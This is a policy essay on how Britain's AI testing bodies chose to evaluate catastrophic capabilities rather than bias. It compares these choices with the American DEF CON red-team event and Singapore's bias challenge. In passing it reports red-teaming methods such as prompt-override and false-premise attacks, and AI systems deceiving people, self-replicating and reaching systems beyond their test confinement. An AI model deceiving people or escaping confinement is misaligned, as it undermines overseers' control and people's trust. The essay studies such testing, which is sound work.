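In Britain, at least, no public body could do this work, since the department had only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. But private organisations were already doing some of it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind survey of safety tests, cites work by other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, as examples of testing whether a model gives out harmful biological information.

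The size of the gap depended on the risk. For autonomous replication, the Taskforce mainly brought ARC Evals' existing private test into government, but for cybersecurity it had to commission new evaluations.

A public version of a private test still has some value. Suppose a developer plans to delay any model that completes six of 12 dangerous tasks, and its new model completes five. The developer chose the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use, and slightly different choices might have produced a sixth success. A delay would also cost the developer money. A public tester with nothing to sell has less reason to favour the lower score, although AISI could not have stopped the release whatever the result.

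The shortage of public testers explains why the government needed a team, but not why the team tested the subjects it did. The department could not test unreleased models for bias either, so the choice of subjects needs a separate defence.

### How much of the work needed secrets?

The department offered secrecy as one such defence. Its claim that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" was too strong if taken literally, since RAND's experiment on planning an attack used nothing classified.

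The argument is more convincing when limited to answers that only people with access to secret information can check. Suppose a model describes ten steps for making a weapon, nine of which are in textbooks. A university biologist could check those nine. If the tenth depends on something that only an old weapons programme discovered, the biologist could not tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and so would give a dangerous model and a harmless one the same mark. An official who had read the programme's files could tell them apart. Secrecy also matters after the test, because a detailed account of the tasks might help someone plan an attack. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

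The secrecy argument applies to parts of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not to autonomy or deception, because anyone with enough access to a model can check whether it can rent a server or whether it lies about a share trade. The argument therefore gives the least support to the tests that came most clearly from the AI safety community. Defenders of those tests have to rely on the shortage of public testers.

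The state also has powers over discrimination that universities lack. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) upholds and enforces Britain's equality and human rights laws, according to Wired-Gov's *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023). A university that finds a biased model can publish the result, but the EHRC might be able to act on it. If the state should test models because it has special powers, that reasoning also applies to testing for bias.

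### Many bias tests, most of them narrow

Researchers had ways to test language models for bias. Many were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Weidinger and colleagues collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, three weeks before the summit. Of these, 83 dealt with how models represent groups of people.

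Two of the best-known benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, began as tests of whether a program could work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "The surgeon phoned the cleaner because she needed the room tidied," "she" refers to the surgeon. A program that gets this right with "he" but wrong with "she" is relying on a stereotype about surgeons. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, a follow-up to the DeepMind survey, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers now commonly use these narrow tests to assess social bias in general. But a model could resolve every pronoun correctly and still show other biases, such as steering poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy.

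Some benchmarks also measured the wrong things. Weidinger and colleagues described a study which found that one measure of harmful stereotypes included harmless word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A developer could improve its model's score by training it to stop associating such pairs, without making anyone better off.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most bias tests examined either the training data or the model before deployment. Tests of whether AI performs worse for particular groups existed only for some applications, such as reading chest X-rays and certain kinds of facial analysis. Evaluators also have to decide which groups to compare. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three social classes and four age bands make 120 combinations, and collecting 50 answers for each means asking one question 6,000 times. A computer can do that, but researchers working with real people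 would struggle to recruit enough participants from the smaller groups.

### What the surveys counted

Of the 83 evaluations of representation, 60 covered only text. Fourteen tested for links between gender and occupation, and six of those tested nothing else. Several benchmarks covered only skin colour or binary gender. Weidinger and colleagues listed disability, age, religion, nationality and social class among the subjects still needing tests. AISI's career test addressed social class by varying the parents' occupations, so the British team could evidently fill gaps in research on bias as well.

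Rauh and colleagues searched more systematically, up to 15 December 2023, and sorted more than 200 evaluations into six kinds of harm. They counted 95 under representation and toxicity, which includes hateful or offensive output, compared with about 33 per category if a total close to 200 had been split evenly. They found particularly few tests for malicious use (which includes help with weapons and fraud), harms to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The 2023 survey had defined harm to human autonomy to include AI systems that get round meaningful human control.

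These counts are the best evidence that the gap was real. Published tests clustered around bias and offensive language, while the Taskforce concentrated on subjects with few tests. But the counts leave out any tests that companies or security agencies didn't publish, and they depend on how the researchers classified each test. The 2023 survey listed "information and safety" harms, which include hazardous information, among the three areas with the worst shortage of tests, but did not list malicious use. The follow-up listed malicious use but not "information and safety" harms.

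Tests for present harms were also scarce. Both surveys found too few tests of socioeconomic harms, such as damage to employment and greater inequality. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no tests for overreliance, which means trusting a model with critical tasks or tasks it does badly. Two American lawyers had already been fined for using ChatGPT to write court filings that cited invented cases.

A government looking only for untested risks could therefore have started with jobs or overreliance. It would need a further reason to start with weapons, such as the number of people who might die. That is a respectable reason, but it depends on a judgement about severity, which the gap argument was supposed to avoid.

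Counting tests by subject also hides how much each test can reveal. Weidinger and colleagues divided evaluations into three levels:

- Capability tests examine the model and its output. For biology, they might check whether the model gives out harmful information.
- Human interaction tests examine what people do with the model. They might measure how likely someone is to follow dangerous instructions, or how much difficulty a person has in using the model to cause harm.
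- Systemic tests examine effects on society, for instance by modelling how a new biological hazard could spread.

Both surveys found few tests above the first level for any harm, so bias testing had a gap too. Researchers had dozens of tests for biased output, but much less evidence about whether that output changed anyone's decisions.

### Regulators without testers

Other public bodies were already nominally responsible for AI's present harms. In its March 2023 white paper, the government relied on existing regulators to write AI rules for the sectors they oversaw, as Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported. These regulators included the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. The government also had a data ethics body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

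Public bodies had even tested one kind of AI, face recognition, for bias in detail. The American standards agency NIST had measured how errors vary with race and sex, and British police forces had commissioned tests of the software they used. In these tests, the tester knows whether two photographs show the same person and can count the mistakes for each group. If the software matches one in 1,000 pairs of white strangers and ten in 1,000 pairs of black strangers, its rate of false matches is ten times as high for black people. Career advice from a chatbot has no single right answer to check against, so the tester has to invent people who differ in only one respect and compare what the chatbot tells them. Experience of testing face recognition would help with the statistics, but testers would still need to design a new test.

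The regulators had little technical capacity to spare. In June 2023 a minister told Parliament that 20 to 25 people at the EHRC were spending part of their time on how AI affected their area of work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Equalities Office* (2023). That could be enough to advise employers on the law, but testing a frontier model also takes people who can design the prompts and analyse thousands of answers. Eleven days later the EHRC called for "significantly more funding" for regulators like itself. It later said that it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it wished, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*.

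Some tests were possible on a small budget. Anyone with an account can run a public benchmark on a released model. By November 2024, researchers at Stanford had evaluated 24 prominent models on five benchmarks covering six risks, including discrimination (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*). A British regulator could have paid a university to do something similar. This partly supports the government's priorities, because AISI's specialists were less necessary where others could do the work.

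The companies had promised the Taskforce early access to unreleased models, however, and the EHRC had no such arrangement. It therefore could not look for bias in a new model while the developer still had time to correct it before release. This meant that in 2023 the British state could not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and could not test them for bias before release. The Taskforce was the public body best placed to fill either gap, and it began work on both. AISI then put far more of its published effort into dangerous capabilities.

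The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the bodies AISI had expected to build on, also changed direction. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, with the job of helping departments adopt automation and data tools, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024). The unit could still check those tools for bias, but that is different from testing private companies' newest models.

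### Did the money displace work on bias?

If concern about catastrophic risks had displaced concern about bias, the government's spending might show some sign of it. The table compares the funding of the British testers with that of the regulators.

| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The Taskforce | £100 million | Initial investment, announced in April 2023 |
| AISI | The Taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated each year | Rest of the decade, if AISI still needs it |
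| All regulators, for work on AI | £10 million | 2024–25 and 2025–26 |
| The EHRC, for all its work | £17.1 million | Each year |

The Taskforce's initial funding was ten times the regulators' fund, and AISI was to receive more every year. Araujo and colleagues gave AISI's funding as £100 million until 2030, which does not match the yearly payments the department described. The department is the better source for its own plans, but even the lower figure of £100 million, spread over seven years, is about £14 million a year, nearly three times the £5 million a year for regulators.

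The regulators also had to share their money. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 with responsibilities for AI. An equal split would have given each no more than about £385,000 a year, which is less than the Taskforce agreed to pay Faculty for two months' work.

Ministers announced the £10 million on 6 February 2024 as part of a package worth over £100 million, which also paid for research hubs in healthcare and chemical discovery, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. In a later answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said it was still designing a way to share out the money and expected to launch the fund that summer. In May the House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" and wanted the next government to provide support "commensurate to the scale of the task", according to LBC's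 *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024).

These figures show that ministers gave the new testers a much higher priority than the regulators, but not that the testers took money from work on bias. The turn towards safety mainly displaced the Taskforce's original economic plans. The EHRC asked for more money the same month Sunak began describing the £100 million as safety funding, but there is no sign that ministers weighed its request against that funding.

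The government also spent less than the £100 million on testing for catastrophe, because that sum had to cover staff and other work. The Taskforce's six known contracts came to only about £1.3 million. Extra money alone would not have given a regulator early access to models. If anything displaced work on bias, it was probably competition for the time of AISI's researchers, but the published budgets do not show how AISI divided that time.

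### Judging a 2023 decision by later results

By the end of 2025, AISI could show that dangerous capabilities had grown quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The table gives the success rates of leading models on three kinds of task.

| Task | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
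| Self-replication tasks | 5% | 60% |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a cyber task normally requiring more than ten years' experience. Models did less well on a simulated attack on a computer network, which has nine stages. AISI published results for the first three stages, and success rates were still low on the second and third.

In May 2024, most models roughly matched experts in biology, but models later scored well above them. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended questions, while the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%.

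By then AISI had also measured uplift directly, by asking non-experts to write laboratory instructions for work with a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to nine), 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 34%. The ends of the interval would give 24% and 47%, so even the lowest estimate would be a substantial effect.

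However, writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But keener or more capable novices may have used it more. A trial of novices in biology, published in February 2026, found no significant uplift. That result is a reason not to assume that better plans make novices more likely to succeed, though it does not rule out a small benefit.

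The government's choice therefore looks better or worse depending on when you judge it. In July 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that existing tests of weapons development had found "minimal marginal risks". The early attention to biology looked wise after AISI's results in December 2025, but less so after the trial two months later. The case for studying loss of control also changed. In 2025 AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In 2026 agents under test reached real computer systems, which is not replication but suggests that developers cannot always confine the agents they test.

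This evidence cannot settle whether ministers chose well in 2023, because they did not have it then. Whether a town is wise to build a flood wall depends on its reasons at the time, such as an engineers' estimate of a one in five chance of flooding or only a rumour, and not on whether the river later rises.

Later evidence can still test the reasoning behind a decision if that reasoning included a prediction. In February 2024, AISI predicted that models would probably become much more capable in these subjects, and it was right. But that prediction was about the models, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how much harm people could do with them.

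Starting early was also useful regardless of how the risks turned out. AISI can describe how fast cyber capabilities have grown because it has results from 2023. A public tester that started in 2025 would have had to rely on other people's results for the earlier years.

### No comparable record for bias

To use hindsight fairly, we would have to ask the same questions about bias, namely whether models became more or less biased after 2023 and whether another public body took over the tests.

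AISI's published trends do not answer the first question. AISI did not mention bias when it summarised its findings on societal impacts in December 2025. Anyone who judges the 2023 priorities by AISI's later results will therefore see dangers growing in the areas AISI kept measuring, but will not learn whether bias grew, shrank or stayed the same.

On the second question, the EHRC was still short of money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers at a hearing in 2026 that resources were the greatest obstacle to regulating AI, and that there was "a great deal more" the commission would like to do. Computer Weekly reported that the commission's budget remained frozen at £17.1 million, so it could afford less each year as prices rose. AISI had a reason to concentrate on other risks because bodies like the EHRC existed, but that reason is much weaker if the EHRC cannot afford to do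 the work.

The shortage of tests for catastrophic capabilities did not end either. Apollo Research (2024), one of the Taskforce's original partners, talked to other people in the field and concluded that every area of risk had far fewer evaluations than it needed. Many of those people thought existing tests could only spot-check a risk. This is a weakness in the gap argument. AISI could have spent its whole budget on biology and still had a gap to fill there, so a tester can't use the existence of a gap to decide when to move on to another risk.

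AISI could have tracked bias while still running its catastrophic-risk tests. If it had repeated its career test on each of the 30 or more systems it later studied, and published the answers, anyone could see whether newer models had narrowed the gap between their answers for richer and poorer teenagers.

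## What did governments test when they borrowed from other experts?

The British government borrowed mainly from AI safety groups and security specialists, and it tested mainly for catastrophic capabilities. The United States and Singapore also ran public tests of language models, but with different experts and for different risks. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded before she briefly worked with the British team, helped to run an American test in August 2023 and a Singaporean one in late 2024.

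### A public test at a hacker convention

The American plan came four months before the British Taskforce named its partners. On 4 May 2023, seven companies agreed to let the public test their models at the DEF CON convention, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The tests were meant to find out how well the models matched the principles in two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official told reporters that a meeting with company heads the same day would discuss risks in "current and near-term AI development".

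Three groups organised the event. Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges, AI Village brought in hackers who study the security of AI, and SeedAI recruited people who rarely get to test new technology. The government borrowed experts but also supplied its own. Mislove, who worked in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office had helped design the challenges. Chowdhury described the companies and civil society groups as equal partners in the design, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

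Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers on 156 laptops. The testers included 220 students from 18 states and more than 60 Black and brown residents of Greenwood, a historic Black district of Tulsa. Each had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 randomly ordered challenges as possible.

The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge* lists every challenge and the number of conversations people had about it. The table groups the challenges by subject.

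| Subject | What participants tried to make a model do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | Reveal a hidden credit card number, or explain how to spy on someone | 6,768 |
| False information | Invent a law, or make a false claim about a politician | 4,503 |
| Bias | Call one group of people less valuable than others, or repeat a false stereotype | 1,684 |
| Other | Get a sum wrong, contradict itself or claim to be human | 4,514 |

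Only about one conversation in ten was about bias. Including the challenges on human rights abuses and on differences between languages raises the share to 15%. The organisers linked 11 of the 21 challenges to the Blueprint's principle against discrimination by algorithms, but they did so loosely. One of the 11 was to make a model produce false political history.

The participants also influenced what the event tested. They had 2,350 conversations for the credit card challenge and 191 for the challenge to show that a model treated a minority and a majority inconsistently. The challenges were in random order, so the difference probably reflects what people at a hacker convention enjoy, although some challenges may have needed more attempts.

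None of the 21 challenges dealt with biological weapons or autonomous replication. The security challenges also differed from Trail of Bits' work for the British government, which looked at whether a model could help an attacker break into someone else's computer. In one challenge, the model played a company's systems administrator and the participant tried to talk it into granting extra access, which tests whether an attacker can fool a model.

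### What the hackers found

Humane Intelligence published a report in 2024, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gave the success rates. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false claims about the law. They accepted only 24% of submissions in which a model supposedly called a group less valuable, and 20% of those in which it supposedly excused human rights abuses.

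These success rates are the share of submitted conversations that judges accepted, not the share of all conversations in which the models failed. Participants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded. If 100 people try to make a model insult a group, ten submit their conversations and judges accept five, the success rate is 50%, though the model failed in only five of 100 conversations. Across the whole event, judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, but these accepted submissions made up only 15% of all conversations.

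The familiar trick of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a mistake worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the model said the country had large reserves of ore.

The false premises matter because ordinary users can also introduce them by accident. According to the report's summary, included in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), people who share their opinions with a model may accidentally lead it to tell them what they want to hear. A test designed around a "bad actor" could easily miss this.

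The event was less useful for comparing models, because the data did not identify the developers and some had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied complete products with extra safeguards. Staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested, helped write the report, which describes its analysis as independent.

The organisers released the conversations to researchers, whereas AISI kept most of its methods secret. Openness suited the risks tested at DEF CON, because publishing a way to make a chatbot describe an ocean that doesn't exist can do little harm. A public event was a poor way to test for biological risks, whoever organised it, because inviting 2,244 strangers to look for useful advice on weapons would have been reckless.

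The tools could be used for either kind of risk. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that participants at the next year's event used Inspect, free testing software built by the British institute, to look for flaws in a single model.

### American promises and orders

Much of the rest of the American programme in 2023 consisted of promises and instructions to test. Mislove noted that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made to President Biden in July included security testing by independent experts. The commitments mentioned biological and cyber risks as well as wider effects on society, but they were not legally binding.

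Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 dealt with dangerous capabilities and discrimination separately. Companies building the most advanced systems had to give the government the results of red-team tests, as ITPro Today reported. The order also directed the Department of Energy to develop ways of testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Its sections on discrimination mostly concerned systems already in use, in areas such as hiring, housing, welfare and criminal justice. They called on agencies to issue guidance and enforce civil rights law, but did not set up a comparable programme for testing new models for bias.

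The same administration had backed DEF CON's public test for present harms less than three months earlier, so that test is weak evidence of the American government's overall priorities. The May announcement of the event had already mentioned separate work on cybersecurity and biosecurity, in which government specialists would help companies protect their models.

Biden's order to test AI also did not guarantee that the tests would happen. The government gave much of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that had measured racial bias in face recognition, and announced a new AI safety institute within it. The institute planned to work on both "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". But it had no dedicated funding when the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* described it in November 2023, and NIST had only about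 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. By October 2024 the institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In May 2024 NIST launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which looked more closely at users. It combined tests of the model with red-teaming and field tests, in which people use an application much as they would in daily life. For example, a model might answer every question about nutrition correctly in a laboratory and still mislead people who describe their allergies vaguely. Field tests can reveal such failures. Surveys of AI testing in 2023 had found few tests that studied both people and models.

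### Singapore began with companies

Singapore was testing AI systems for fairness before the British Taskforce existed. Its government introduced AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools, in 2022. According to NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, the tools check whether a company has followed good procedures on eight principles but include technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. They were for older kinds of AI, such as programs that score loan applications, whose results are easier to compare than a chatbot's written answers.

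AI Verify came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes Singapore's digital economy. According to a Singaporean presentation published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023), an international standards committee, the government wanted to "crowd in different expertise" from industry, universities and other governments, and for now would focus on helping companies adopt AI safeguards voluntarily.

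On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, announced a "sandbox" for testing generative AI (IMDA, *Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox*, 2023). In a sandbox, companies try out a technology under a regulator's supervision. Where possible, each case was to involve a model's developer, a company using the model and an outside tester, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2023). Marketing-Interactive listed Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the developers, and a bank and a telecoms company among those building applications.

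Companies could be expected to test the products they sell. A bank, for example, wants to know whether its chatbot gives customers wrong information, but it has little reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could copy itself to another server.

The sandbox came with a draft catalogue of existing tests, the AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), which also recommended a minimum set of tests for language models. Singapore's officials had considered catastrophic risks. As the Center for AI Safety noted, the catalogue called for tests of weapons acquisition, cyber-attacks, autonomous replication and deception, but it did not report new results for any of these dangers.

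Singapore continued to rely on companies' experience. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, drew on tests by more than 30 companies.

### Which biases matter in nine countries

In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias. They thought most existing tests dealt with Western concerns. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, for instance, covers prejudices found in the English-speaking United States, so a model could do well on it and still repeat stereotypes about Indian castes or Chinese provinces.

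IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) explains how the organisers chose what to test. Partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped select 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. At two online workshops, the specialists gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which kinds worried them most. Indian participants added caste, while Vietnamese participants were concerned about prejudice against the young, which they contrasted with the prejudice against older people more familiar in the West. The organisers used the votes and discussions to choose four categories of bias, and added a fifth for biases specific to one country.

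Here the borrowed experts clearly influenced the test's content, but only after IMDA had decided to test for bias. The method also gave people from the region some of the influence that critics of the Bletchley summit had demanded. But voting can overlook small or unpopular groups. No country put disability or sexual orientation among its top three concerns, so neither became a separate category.

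The 54 specialists met in Singapore and tested four models, in English and in their regional languages. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users. For example, they could ask how to raise doubts about keeping a colleague who might soon be pregnant, but not for a story about a woman who failed at work because women are less capable. The specialists flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or about 60%. In a later online round, 308 people from seven countries flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887, again about 60%.

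In Singapore, 86.1% of the accepted answers needed only one prompt, and IMDA concluded that bias was easy to find in everyday use. The result does show that one ordinary-looking question can be enough to produce a biased answer, but the scoring system encouraged participants to find such questions. They earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for succeeding with three prompts.

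The comparison between languages is even harder to interpret. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted answers, which IMDA took as a sign that models' safeguards might be weaker outside English. It acknowledged that participants' language skills had affected the result. The number of attempts in each language also affects this share. If people flag 700 answers in regional languages and 300 in English, and annotators accept 60% of each, regional languages will account for 70% of the accepted answers.

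Some of the questions were also leading. One participant told the model that a neighbour cooked very smelly food and asked, in Hindi, which part of India she came from. The model had to reply in one word and named the state of Uttar Pradesh. Another model, or the same model asked again, might have named a different state. IMDA recognised that a model forced to choose between two groups might pick the one mentioned first, and suggested repeating such questions with the order reversed.

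The Singapore challenge was better than AISI's career test at discovering biases that a test designer in London or California might never think of, but the career test's matched profiles made it better at measuring a particular bias. IMDA planned to turn the challenge's results into a standard set of questions so that researchers could compare models properly. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presented the challenge as AI safety work that supported testing by the international network of institutes.

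### Comparing the cases

The table compares the testing programmes. It leaves out the American commitments and executive order, which asked for tests but were not tests themselves.

| Case | Who supplied the expertise | What they tested | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023–24 | Mainly AI safety groups, security and biology specialists, and recruits from AI companies | Mainly biology, cyber-attacks, autonomy and safeguards, with two early tests of bias | Summary results, with most methods kept secret |
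| DEF CON, 2023 | Humane Intelligence, AI Village, SeedAI, AI companies and the White House science office | Security, privacy, false information and bias | The challenges, success rates and conversations |
| ARIA, from 2024 | Mainly NIST | Models and their effects on users | A plan for the pilot in 2024 |
| AI Verify, from 2022 | IMDA and companies | Fairness, explainability and robustness of older kinds of AI | Free testing software |
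| Singapore's sandbox, 2023 | Model developers, companies using the models and outside testers | Planned tests of particular products | A draft catalogue of existing tests |
| Singapore's challenge, 2024 | Humane Intelligence and specialists in Asian languages and societies | Cultural bias | Methods, categories, results and examples |

Governments that borrowed different experts did test different risks, but there are only three governments here, and the cases are not independent. Humane Intelligence worked on both public events that tested chatbots for bias, so their similarity may reflect one organisation's interests and methods. The evidence would be stronger if unrelated specialists in discrimination had led several governments to test for bias.

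The governments also had different aims, and each aim favoured certain risks before anyone hired an evaluator. Britain wanted to learn about dangers in the newest models, including some not yet released. The White House wanted the public to examine existing models, and Singapore wanted to help companies make products that people would trust.

The timing suggests that officials in the United States and Singapore had chosen some of the risks before they chose the experts, which makes it harder to tell whether the experts influenced what was tested. The White House had published its Blueprint, which included a principle against discrimination, in autumn 2022. Singapore had included fairness in AI Verify more than two years before its challenge with Humane Intelligence. When IMDA ran a second challenge in January 2026, it worked with Terra Systems, a cybersecurity firm, and tested for leaks of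 private data instead of bias, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

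## Did the evaluators choose the risks, or did the choice of risks select the evaluators?

At least four processes could have matched Britain's borrowed specialists to the risks it tested, and each should have left different traces in the documents.

| Explanation | What the documents should show |
|---|---|
| The evaluators brought their own priorities | A risk enters the government's plans only after its specialists arrive |
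| Ministers had already chosen frontier risk and hired to match | Ministers or officials name a risk before its specialists arrive, and pay for tests that do not yet exist |
| The state tested whatever the available people could test | Ready-made tests come first, and risks without testers go untested however serious they are |
| Security agencies and AI companies set the agenda | A risk enters the plans after the agencies assess it or the companies raise it |

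More than one of these explanations can be true, and the answer may differ from risk to risk. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a group that signed up in September cannot have caused a decision in June through its work as an evaluator. But dates alone cannot settle the question, because a minister who names a risk in March may have heard about it from a lobbyist in February.

### One sentence in a white paper

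The earliest evidence is the UK government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which predates the Taskforce. In it, the government planned a central team to monitor risks that no single regulator covered. These included "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biosecurity risks and existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any task a person can.

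The white paper left discrimination to existing regulators. In one case study, a hypothetical recruitment firm used software that might discriminate when shortlisting candidates. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office would work with other regulators on guidance for such firms, including ways to detect bias. The government had therefore made regulators responsible for bias and a central team responsible for catastrophic risks before it had a Taskforce to test for either.

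This only modestly supports the view that ministers chose the risks first. Existential risk was covered in part of one sentence, and the central team was to monitor it, not test models for it. Officials also wrote that a "pro-innovation approach" meant tolerating some risk.

Outside lobbying may have helped put the sentence there. A researcher on a programme partly run by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the sentence "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the centre and identified as an effective altruist, said later that year that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and that he was not sure they had got better at it. Steady lobbying is a poor explanation, though, for why ministers went from one sentence to a global summit within about three months.

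### From April to June

Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), published in the *Financial Times* in mid-April, warned that a superintelligent computer could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". It also described a safety test in which GPT-4 got a worker on a hiring site to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. Hogarth was already interested in the kind of behaviour that ARC Evals and Apollo Research would later test for the government.

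Ministers launched the Taskforce less than two weeks later, and the article had no obvious effect on their plans. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described a project to develop British models that would rival ChatGPT. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* quoted a statement promising that the Taskforce would prioritise "safety and reliability", so the government was already talking about safety before Hogarth joined. At that stage, though, it treated safety mainly as a means to wider adoption, not as a reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

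In April, about two months before Hogarth's appointment, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had also begun research for a paper on the future risks of frontier AI. By September, more than 50 experts had contributed.

On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The joint statement did not mention bias. Less than three weeks later, Sunak was describing the Taskforce's £100 million as safety funding. The timing fits the view that the companies influenced him, but the statement does not record who raised existential threats. It also linked the companies' promise to work with the Taskforce mainly to improving AI capability and public services, so the Taskforce's purpose had not yet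 fully changed.

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety organised a public letter calling AI an extinction risk, and Sunak responded that he was looking at the issue very carefully. The Center became a Taskforce partner in September. It may have influenced ministers in May, but as a campaigner rather than an evaluator.

In his speech on 12 June, Sunak said that AI's pioneers were warning of dangers including "the most extreme risks of all". He wanted access to the companies' models partly "to help build better evaluations". Ministers had therefore decided to evaluate the newest models for safety when the department still had one specialist. The Taskforce's partners started work later, so their work cannot explain that decision.

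But Sunak had not said what to test for. Neither his speech nor the UK government's announcement of Hogarth's appointment six days later named biological weapons, cyber-attacks or autonomous replication as something to evaluate. In the announcement, the Technology Secretary, Chloe Smith, spoke of "responsible and ethical" development, which could have meant addressing bias just as well as biological risks. A chair with different interests could have followed the same instructions and built a different programme.

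### What the chair and his advisers brought with them

Critics can therefore reply that the people who would choose the partners brought the evaluators' outlook into government before any partner arrived, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The government gave Hogarth "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's lone specialist, had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. The Taskforce then brought in Rajkumar's doctoral supervisor, David Krueger, to help plan its research. In June, Matt Clifford told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government or going there on secondment.

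The reply is much stronger for the months after June than for those before. Ministers appointed Hogarth two months after he had set out his fears in a national newspaper and six days after Sunak's speech, so they almost certainly knew his views. They seem to have hired him to match a decision they had already made, and he then had considerable freedom to decide what it meant in practice.

Hogarth's published views also suggested a broader programme than his critics expected. In April he had written that AI's present and future harms overlap and that "we should tackle both concurrently and urgently", which fits the Taskforce's decision to recruit specialists in social harms. But his examples of present harms were mostly about how chatbots and fakes affect people. They included a man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, users who grieved when an app changed their artificial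 companions, and scams using cloned voices. He mentioned bias mainly as the concern of people who thought the debate about extinction was a distraction. AISI's later work on psychological effects is closer to Hogarth's examples than to research on discrimination, although other people, including Chris Summerfield, had their own reasons to pursue it.

### A company founder's list of priorities

In July, Jack Clark's essay *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* ranked the jobs he thought the Taskforce should take on. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he wrote the essay while on paternity leave and stressed that it might not match the company's views.

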